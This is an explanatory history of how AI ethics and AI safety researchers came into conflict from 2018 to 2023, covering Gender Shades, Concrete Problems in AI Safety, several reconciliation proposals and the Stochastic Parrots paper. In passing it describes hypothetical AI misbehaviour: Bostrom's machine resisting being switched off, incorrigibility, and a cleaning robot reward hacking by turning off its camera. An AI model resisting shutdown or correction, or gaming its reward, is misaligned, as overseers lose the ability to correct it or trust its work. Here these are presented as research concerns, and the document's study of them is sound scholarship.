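# How AI ethics and AI safety researchers came to see each other as opponents, 2018 to 2023

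## The two research communities and their vocabulary

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, for six months. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had warned about such models in a 2021 paper, replied that the signatories were worrying about imagined future dangers while companies were already doing harm.

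The AI ethics and AI safety research communities both thought that AI companies were moving fast and under too little control. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, labour, power and the harms of AI systems already in use. AI safety is research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and doing what people intend, and much of it is motivated by the prospect of human extinction. Around 2018 people commonly called the first set of concerns "near-term" and the second "long-term". The labels stuck, though they were rough, since many safety researchers ran experiments on the systems of the day. In 2018 the two communities had different founders and reading lists, but there was not yet much conflict between them.

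### AI ethics

The field grew out of small workshops. The best known, on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), had run for over four years by January 2018, and others covered recommender systems, language processing and the transparency of data. In February 2018 the organisers brought this work together at New York University's law school for the first FAT* conference (read "FAT star", after the programmer's wildcard). The conference, renamed ACM FAccT after its 2020 meeting, was small, with 17 peer-reviewed papers announced and more than 450 people expected. Lawyers and social scientists took part alongside computer scientists and statisticians, which was unusual for a computing event. One of the two prize-winning papers was a case study of software that helps staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to follow up.

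A second conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), had met in New Orleans three weeks earlier. In November 2017 New York University had opened the AI Now Institute, which NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes as a centre for the social implications of AI. Its founders were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google. The institute worked with the American Civil Liberties Union, and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund sat on its advisory board, so civil-rights lawyers were involved in the field from early on.

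*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that outsiders most often associate with the first FAT* conference, illustrates well how the field argued. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They first checked two standard collections of test faces and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a program could do badly on dark skin and still score well. They then built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because they had many women in parliament and lay at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which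 Buolamwini and Gebru split in the middle into "lighter" and "darker".

Over all 1,270 faces the programs were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, which a company might well have thought good enough to sell. Broken down by group, the share of faces that each program got wrong looked like this:

| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
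| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women, so neither skin tone nor sex alone explains the pattern of errors.

To check whether worse photographs of the African subjects explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits only, where picture quality was good and skin colour varied most. The gap remained, and every error that Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman. The South African set contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, however, which weakens the check. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin colour itself was the cause, and allowed that it might go together with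 facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data. Either way, companies were selling a product that failed one group of people far more often than another, and the headline accuracy figure did not show this.

### AI safety

AI safety started further from the computer science departments. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Both were thinking about artificial general intelligence, or AGI: a hypothetical or intended system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. (Definitions vary, and some of the later disputes turn on whether the term means anything definite.)

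Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, including a trivial one that somebody specified carelessly. Whatever the goal, the machine will be better able to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. So a machine much more intelligent than its makers, with a goal slightly different from theirs, has reason to resist them and may well succeed. In Bostrom's standard example, a system told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. This is an extreme case of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

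In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought together established AI researchers and people who shared this worry at a meeting in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, and many researchers signed it. Two years later the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. Some concern self-improving machines, but others deal with privacy and AI in the courts, which AI ethics researchers also worked on.

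The engineers' version of AI safety dates from June 2016, when six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a system designed and deployed for a particular task did something harmful that nobody expected. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

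- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because the quickest route runs through it.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess should not turn off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper even though nobody has time to check each decision.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into a power socket.
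- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and it ought to notice the difference.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left extinction out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." They wrote that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents, and that doing so can make the discussion needlessly speculative. They placed MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical than their own. Still, their five problems are closely connected to that community's concerns. Roytburg and Miller match the side-effects problem to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, and scalable oversight to the question of how people could supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves. Some readers took the five problems as ordinary engineering, and others took them as the first steps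 toward controlling a superintelligence.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates of expected value to decide how to do the most good, was a main funder and recruiter for AI safety work in these years. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and "strong" longtermism makes it the top priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small cut in the chance of extinction has enormous expected value, and AI safety starts to look like one of the best things a person can do. Someone can work on reward hacking without believing any of this. Critics later wrote as if the belief and the work went together, and some of the disputes that followed were about how far this was true.

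### Training, methods and employers

Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to trace failures to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers trace them to social systems that were unjust before anyone automated them. Safety researchers learned their approach from philosophy, mathematics and machine learning, and ethics researchers learned theirs from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The two groups can therefore understand the same word differently. To a safety researcher, "aligning" a system means getting it to pursue the intended goal reliably, whereas an ethics researcher is likely to ask first whose goal it is.

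*Gender Shades* and *Concrete Problems* also differ in what they use as evidence. Buolamwini and Gebru tested face classifiers that anyone could buy, named the companies, and found that the products failed more often on Black women. Amodei and colleagues mostly reasoned about a hypothetical robot and proposed experiments for others to run. An audit can only find harm in systems that somebody has already built. A thought experiment can address dangers from systems that do not exist yet, but it can go wrong without anyone noticing.

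Publishing habits pulled the groups further apart. AI ethics had two peer-reviewed conferences, AIES and FAccT, while AI safety had none of its own. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) took its ethics papers from the complete proceedings of both conferences since 2018, but its safety papers had to be gathered from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and a number of individual authors. A good deal of safety research appeared as preprints or on blogs, and MIRI had decided to keep most of its work unpublished on security grounds. A sociologist or lawyer who wanted to know what safety researchers thought would have had to know which websites to read.

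Large technology companies paid for work in both fields, though each field also had its own institutions. Safety had non-profits and university centres such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and ethics had AI Now. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* appeared. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain. Google also helped to fund the first FAT* conference, together with Facebook's research arm and the MacArthur Foundation. Who paid for what, and how much, later became a separate dispute.

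### A loose border

In 2018 the term "AI safety" did not yet reliably refer to one camp. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) listed the AI Now Institute's four research areas as labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and "safety and critical infrastructure".

The first AIES conference is the clearest case of the two subjects being discussed at the same event. Its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, invited work on fairness and transparency in the same list as "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". The programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors. The programme committee included Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, both known for work on the control of advanced AI, and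 the philosopher Shannon Vallor, known for work on the ethics of present technology. The conference opened with a public panel on the advent of superhuman intelligence. The next morning, an hour on value alignment was followed directly by an hour on bias and fairness. In the value alignment session, Ryan Carey spoke on "incorrigibility", the failure of a system to accept correction from people.

It is unclear how much this proves, because each session ended with a panel of its own speakers. The alignment and fairness speakers each discussed their own topic, and the format gave neither group a reason to answer the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", which describes the 2018 programme fairly well. Still, a few people and institutes worked on both topics, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, whose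 director, Stephen Cave, sat on the AIES committee. Several of the early proposals for joining near-term and long-term work came from that circle.

Two years later the vocabulary was still unsettled. In the statistical survey *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), three researchers in Zagreb, counted papers published from 1985 to 2019 and divided "AI safety" into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. Their search areas included AI ethics, fairness and privacy as well as reward hacking and safe exploration. They put fairness and value alignment under the same technical heading, "specification", which covers defining what a system is for. They also called value alignment the most important topic in the long run because of the danger from machines more capable than people. They searched databases by keyword and did not read every paper, so the survey shows how three outsiders classified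 the research, and many of the fairness researchers they included might have objected to the "AI safety" label.

The narrower usage existed at the same time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defined AI safety as a field focused on long-term risks from the creation of AGI, then named *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper, though Amodei and colleagues had deliberately avoided framing safety that way.

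### Early friction

There was hostility before 2018. The best-known example is Crawford's opinion essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which the New York Times published in June 2016, the same month *Concrete Problems* appeared. Crawford wrote that warnings about superintelligence from people like Bostrom and Elon Musk had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" was a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into machine-learning systems. She ended by saying that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially intelligent apex predator", while for people who already faced bias "the threats are here".

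In October 2016, Crawford repeated the first point in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a *Nature* article written with the law professor Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future impact of AI were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

Crawford's essay makes two arguments that later writers often ran together. The first is that superintelligence was taking too large a share of the limited attention of the public and funders. This assumes that the money and conference time would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination, which is hard to establish. The second argument is about who gets to decide what counts as a danger. Even if it is entirely right, the danger Bostrom described could still be real, because wealthy men who worry about a risk for self-interested reasons can be correct about it. Neither argument fits *Concrete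 Problems* very well, since it declared strong support for work on fairness and privacy and expected "fruitful intersection" between those subjects and its own.

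## Early proposals to reconcile near-term and long-term concerns, 2018 to 2021

While Crawford was warning that fear of superintelligence distracted people from discrimination, others were already trying to reconcile the two sides. In October 2016, the month of her *Nature* article with Calo, Seth Baum wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the sides had more common ground than they thought, because some actions would help against both near and distant dangers (Baum, 2016). Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation as a whole. Between 2018 and 2021, he and six other scholars wrote four academic papers about the split, before the pause letter brought it into the news.

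### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists, who want attention to go to AI that exists now or soon will, and futurists, who want it to go to AI that might one day transform the world. Many futurists hold the view now called longtermism, which Baum traced to the principle that all human lives count equally, including future ones. He noted that racial bias in criminal sentencing, one of Crawford's examples, may have little effect on the long-run course of humanity, so a strict futurist would set it aside. He found it ironic that the principle of equality can lead one person to oppose the bias and another to ignore it.

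His presentists are a mixed group. They include Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars; engineers who feared that grand predictions would damage their reputations; and Crawford, who objected that companies were selling discriminatory products. Ng and Crawford agreed that superintelligence was getting too much attention, but they probably agreed on little else.

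Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who think researchers should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Crawford and Bostrom would then be on the same side, opposed to engineers who don't see the consequences of AI as their responsibility. Together they could persuade more researchers to care about consequences and help governments hire people who understood the technology. They could also support technical work that is useful in both the near and long term, and Baum gave *Concrete Problems* as an example. He advised leading with present-day issues because researchers and politicians cared more about those.

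Baum rewrote a passage of Crawford's essay to show how this would sound. In his version, "intellectual triumphalism", the habit of celebrating AI as a feat of science, distracts from inequality, unsafe self-driving cars, military uses and possibly extinction. He kept her words about inequality at work, at home and in the courts, but cut her sentence about sexism and racism and her complaint that affluent white men were deciding which dangers counted.

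In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment for the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. The journal had invited the comment, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which ÓhÉigeartaigh ran. They argued that people with long-term worries should study present problems, because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could affect long-term outcomes. People with short-term worries could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

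This exchange is slightly uneven. Long-term researchers get a reason, based on their own goals, to care about privacy and bias, while short-term researchers get some useful methods. Someone who audits welfare software could take up forecasting without coming to think that superintelligence matters.

### Four questions under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper for the 2020 AIES conference, Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently and that relying on the distinction risked "fuelling conflict". Miles Brundage's guide to careers in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly "when AI is much more advanced than it is today". The effects of an old system fifty years from now don't clearly fit either definition.

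Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate, and treated each as a matter of degree. The table applies these questions to software that ranks job applicants.

| Dimension | The question | Software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the issue come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems? | Today's AI. |
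| Impacts | Do the effects come at once or much further into the future? | Both. An applicant loses a job this week. If most employers' software marks down the same group for twenty years, its members also lose seniority, savings and pensions. |
| Certainty | Do people understand the issue well, or is it speculative? | Mixed. An auditor can measure whom the software rejects now, but can only guess at the effect over twenty years. |
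| Extremity | Is the harm large enough to put ahead of others? | Modest at one firm, and large if most employers buy the same product. Nobody expects it to end humanity. |

People usually call hiring software a near-term issue. The label fits the technology, which is already in use, but it can obscure the software's lasting effects and so influence what gets studied. A researcher who cares about lasting effects may skip hiring software because of the label, while a fairness auditor may count this year's rejections without considering their cumulative effect over twenty years. Prunkl and Whittlestone were worried about this gap and asked how injustice from current systems could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

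They also drew a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other, and placed research groups on it. They put AI Now in the corner for present systems and immediate effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford along the top, which covered the long-run effects of AI at every level of capability. They put their own work in the area for medium-to-long-term effects of present systems and those expected fairly soon, which they thought other researchers had neglected.

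*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, from the University of Cambridge, makes a practical argument for that middle ground. Early in a technology's life nobody can predict its effects well, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Looking 5 to 15 years ahead might avoid both difficulties.

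The labels also led people to argue past each other. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom by citing a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when such a system arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to make progress.

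Prunkl and Whittlestone did not claim that clearer language would end every disagreement. They suspected that the tension between certainty and extremity was central, since the problems people understand best are rarely the most extreme ones they can imagine. They also pointed to moral questions, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later, and whether to help the worst off first. Other disagreements were factual, such as how fast AI will improve. Someone who thinks the worst off come first will probably work on AI and social justice whatever they conclude about the other questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to say what they mean by "near-term", state their assumptions, and find out why others chose different problems.

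Shorter forecasts later became another reason to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that as late as 2021 forecasters tended to put transformative AI decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and he wrote that calling something "long-term" when leading experts thought it might happen within the decade "invites confusion". By then most people spoke of AI ethics and AI safety instead. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the two as overlapping communities.

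### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were willing to leave the disagreement unresolved. They wanted researchers to influence policy, and thought governments would listen more to a united group than to several quarrelling ones. They feared that public quarrels would "poison the well", leading officials to see the researchers as competing interest groups. They added that believing in a split can help cause one.

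Stix and Maas drew their evidence from history. In their reading, a public dispute in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field and reduced its political influence. They contrasted this with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to a few concrete goals, won over officials, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Stix and Maas chose the cases and the missile scientists already agreed on what they wanted, while AI researchers did not.

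The idea for the proposal came from Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who wrote about "incompletely theorized agreements" in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1995. People who cannot agree on a theory can often agree on a particular decision and make it without settling the theory. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible. They would use the method only when the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end in the time available and a shared practical problem is urgent.

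Suppose a government proposes that companies must test hiring software before they use it. One supporter wants to stop employers from discriminating. Another thinks little about hiring but wants officials to get into the habit of testing AI systems before release, because future systems may be dangerous. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing on the reason for it.

Stix and Maas thought that four areas of policy could work like this:

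- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Some people worry about criminals, misinformation and the abuse of vulnerable groups, and others about what happens if developers of very advanced AI publish everything.
- Rules on military AI. Activists, lawyers and institutions with both outlooks, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked on this together for years.
- Protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, which damages a society's ability to make decisions about present and future problems alike.
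- Limits on surveillance and manipulation. People focused on the present object to companies and governments steering behaviour. People focused on the far future fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to fix its values in place indefinitely.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement that leaves its reasons unstated could break without warning when circumstances changed, because nobody had worked out its limits. It could also cut short a debate that might have led both groups to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be agreement on something like "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and makes the real differences harder to discuss. They also admitted that their method assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute.

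None of the four areas is mainly about discrimination in hiring, lending or policing, or about working conditions, although these were central subjects for AI ethics. Among other topics the two groups could research together, Stix and Maas did suggest, in half a sentence, whether publicly naming a company's biased product makes the company fix it. This would be a natural follow-up to *Gender Shades*.

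### Who wrote the proposals and who answered

Four of the seven authors worked at institutes devoted to catastrophic risk or humanity's long-term future: Baum at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Maas at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Prunkl at the Future of Humanity Institute. Cave and Whittlestone were at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which covered a wider range of topics. Stix was at Eindhoven University of Technology and coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while she was writing. The Centre for the Governance of AI still lists *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* among its research.

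These proposals came from a small, connected group of researchers. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) cited the three papers that had appeared by then, and Stix and Maas thanked Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments on their paper.

A direct reply to these proposals from the scholars around FAT* or AI Now is hard to find. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published summaries of Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and of Stix and Maas's, so the proposals reached readers in AI ethics. The closest thing to an answer came in July 2023, when the linguist Emily Bender published *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, though she was responding to journalists rather than to these papers. In the passage that OODA Loop reproduced, she objected to any account that put people with "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and people addressing actual harms on two sides of one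 debate.

Her objection also applies to Prunkl and Whittlestone, because they began by describing a single community that wanted AI to be safe and beneficial. The two groups shared the AIES programme in 2018, but they had developed separately and had never been one community, so "reconciliation" is an odd word here.

The authors' positions may help explain why so few people in AI ethics took up the proposals. Baum said he favoured neither faction, and he urged futurists to put present issues first. But he also expected some researchers who came in through present issues to accept the ethical case for the long term, which would enlarge the long-term faction. He thought this was good for everyone. A reader who already suspected that talk of extinction was crowding out work on racism could reasonably have seen his argument as a recruitment plan. Still, this explanation holds only if people read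 the proposals and rejected them, and the lack of response is equally consistent with their never having read them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone may also have been trying to settle a disagreement about ideas when much of the anger was about power and standing. The best evidence is their treatment of Crawford's 2016 essay. They cited her "distraction" line as an example of the argument that extinction risks are too speculative, which places it under certainty, one of their four dimensions. None of the four covers her other complaint, about who gets to decide what counts as a danger, and a more precise definition of "long-term" does not answer it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) returned to the same split and called for separating the evaluation of particular risks from "the politics of risk".

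Stix and Maas came closest to dealing with power, since they wrote about winning influence and warned against treating public attention as a fixed quantity to fight over, but they meant the whole field's influence over governments. They said little about influence within the field, such as which group would speak for the united front or choose its first campaign.

Activists, lawyers and the Future of Life Institute worked together on military AI for years, which suggests that rivalry over power and standing does not fully explain the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Perhaps cooperation was easier on this issue because they wanted similar rules and did not have to decide whose concerns should take priority.

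## The Stochastic Parrots paper and its argument

While Stix and Maas were looking for policies that both groups could support, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* made the disagreement much harder to set aside. In this paper, presented at the FAccT conference in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can also produce text. In 2019 Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. By 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion.

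Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington wrote the paper with Gebru, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell had led an AI ethics team at Google, which had demanded the paper's withdrawal. Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgements, seven people did the work, but some had to remove their names on their employer's orders. The paper used existing research, with no new experiments, to argue for weighing the costs before building larger language models.

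### Carbon, and who pays for it

Bender and colleagues first discuss energy use. Their main figure comes from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others, who estimated that developing one model with "neural architecture search", in which a computer tries out many designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Strubell's group also estimated that this kind of search cost $150,000 in computing for a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

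Bender and colleagues argue that the people who bear the environmental harm from large language models are rarely the ones who benefit. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people recently affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

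A month later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, who knew how Google had run the search, showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the 284-tonne estimate was far too high. Strubell's group had assumed that Google tested every design on a full-size task, but Google had used a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best designs. The estimate was 88 times too high for Google, with its efficient chips and data centres, and 18.7 times too high for an average organisation.

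| Source of emissions | Tonnes of CO2 or equivalent |
|---|---|
| The search, as Strubell's group estimated it | 284 |
| The same search at an average organisation | about 15 |
| The same search as Google ran it | 3.2 |
| Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model | 552 |
| A passenger jet flying from San Francisco to New York and back | 180 |
| One average person in a year | 5 |

Bender and colleagues also wrote that Strubell's group had trained the model, when the group had only estimated its emissions using another team's paper. A search needs to be run only once, because other developers can reuse the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues calculated that reusing this design for a single Google chatbot saved about 15 times the emissions of the search.

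Seven of the nine people who made the correction worked at Google, including Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, so they had better data but also a stake in the answer. But their explanation is specific, and it doesn't reflect badly on Strubell's group, because Google had not published the information an outsider would have needed. Patterson and colleagues concluded, as Bender and colleagues had, that developers should measure and report the energy they use.

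The correction removes the paper's most striking number but doesn't settle the argument. OpenAI actually trained GPT-3, and doing so emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure. But that is what about 110 average people emit in a year, which makes no measurable difference to the Maldives. The fairness argument therefore depends on the industry's total emissions, including those from running models, which for most companies takes more energy than training them.

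Forecasts of that total differed. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink (2022)* reported a 65-fold cut in emissions for the same task within two years. Efficiency gains of that size reduce the total only if companies don't use them to build bigger models. Duran (2026) interviewed Gebru in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* five years after *Stochastic Parrots*, and she was still making the environmental case, by then against data centres she considers unnecessary.

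### Whose text the models learn from

Bender and colleagues argue that training data taken from the web doesn't represent everyone, however large the sample, because some people have no internet access, harassment drives others off the big sites, and a program that collects pages by following links tends to miss small communities, such as older people blogging about ageism.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's writers found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls, and Wikipedia is another common source of training data. The Reddit figures are weaker evidence of who wrote the training data than they seem, because Reddit users chose the pages but mostly didn't write them.

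Developers then filter the data they collect. OpenAI trained a classifier to select web pages for GPT-3 that resembled GPT-2's training data, so the Reddit users' taste carried over into a much larger model. Google cleaned the data for Switch-C partly by removing every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words are about sex, but one is "twink", a slang term for a young gay man, so the filter that removes pornography also removes pages that gay people wrote for each other. Bender and colleagues wrote that this effect was undoubtedly there, which is plausible, but nobody had measured its size.

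"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claims that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population, but it offers no direct comparison. Its closest evidence is a study that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. The study also showed that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text even from inoffensive prompts.

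Language models can also become outdated as social views change. After the Black Lives Matter protests, Wikipedia editors wrote more about police shootings and went back to add earlier ones. A model trained on the older text would keep repeating the older view until it was retrained, which is expensive. Bender and colleagues call this "value-lock". It resembles the "value lock-in" that Stix and Maas discussed, but is nearer-term and smaller in scale.

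"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document. Otherwise they incur "documentation debt", meaning that their datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. This limit on size would have ruled out most of the leading models in 2021. It is the paper's most demanding recommendation, and it would hold even if the paper were wrong that language models produce text without reference to meaning.

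### The octopus

The claim that gave the paper its title goes back to an argument Bender had been having for years. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. Two years later Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned it into a formal argument that won a prize at the main conference in computational linguistics. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

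Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intent i. Understanding means working out i from e. Somebody who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut, and a listener who shuts it has understood. A system trained only on text is given many examples of e but never i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the pairs.

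In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what a coconut is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", B's usual reply to similar messages. A, who has been supplying the meaning of the octopus's messages, is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus fails because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" to anything.

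Bender and Koller also give a programming example. They imagine a system that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. They argue that asking it to run a program would be absurd, because its data never included the information needed to do so. They concede that some of the code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a system able to recognise these would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the form and something outside it.

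Bender and colleagues carried this into the 2021 paper, where they wrote that a language model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by chance.) Readers find the text coherent because people automatically look for an intention behind words.

### What follows if the octopus argument is right

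If Bender and Koller are right, a system trained only to predict text does not understand it in their sense, and a good score on a language test doesn't prove otherwise. Their evidence for the second point was that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers removed misleading cues in the wording.

Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to systems that also learn from photographs, interaction, or tasks that connect language to something else. GPT-3 was close to the kind of system the argument does cover, one trained only on text. Later chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and many learn from images and from running code. By the 2020 paper's standard, these chatbots have some grounding, though how much is an open question.

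It is also little help in predicting what a system will be able to do. Bender and Koller did make such a prediction. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!", and they argued that nobody could get by on form alone, since people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That assumes the only alternative to understanding is memorising. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction was wrong, whether they have acquired some understanding or the task never required it.

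One popular objection is that Helen Keller acquired concepts without sight or hearing, so no particular sense is necessary. Bender (2026) replied in lecture slides that the comparison dehumanises deafblind people by likening them to something that isn't human. The 2020 paper contains a simpler answer. Keller had touch, and a teacher who spelled words into her hand while they attended to the same object, which is the kind of contact with the world that the octopus lacks.

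"Stochastic Parrots" makes a stronger claim than Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, which allowed that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. In 2021, Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text rests on a communicative intent or on "any model of the world". Their denial of intent follows from their definitions, but whether a language model contains a model of the world is an empirical question that researchers can now investigate.

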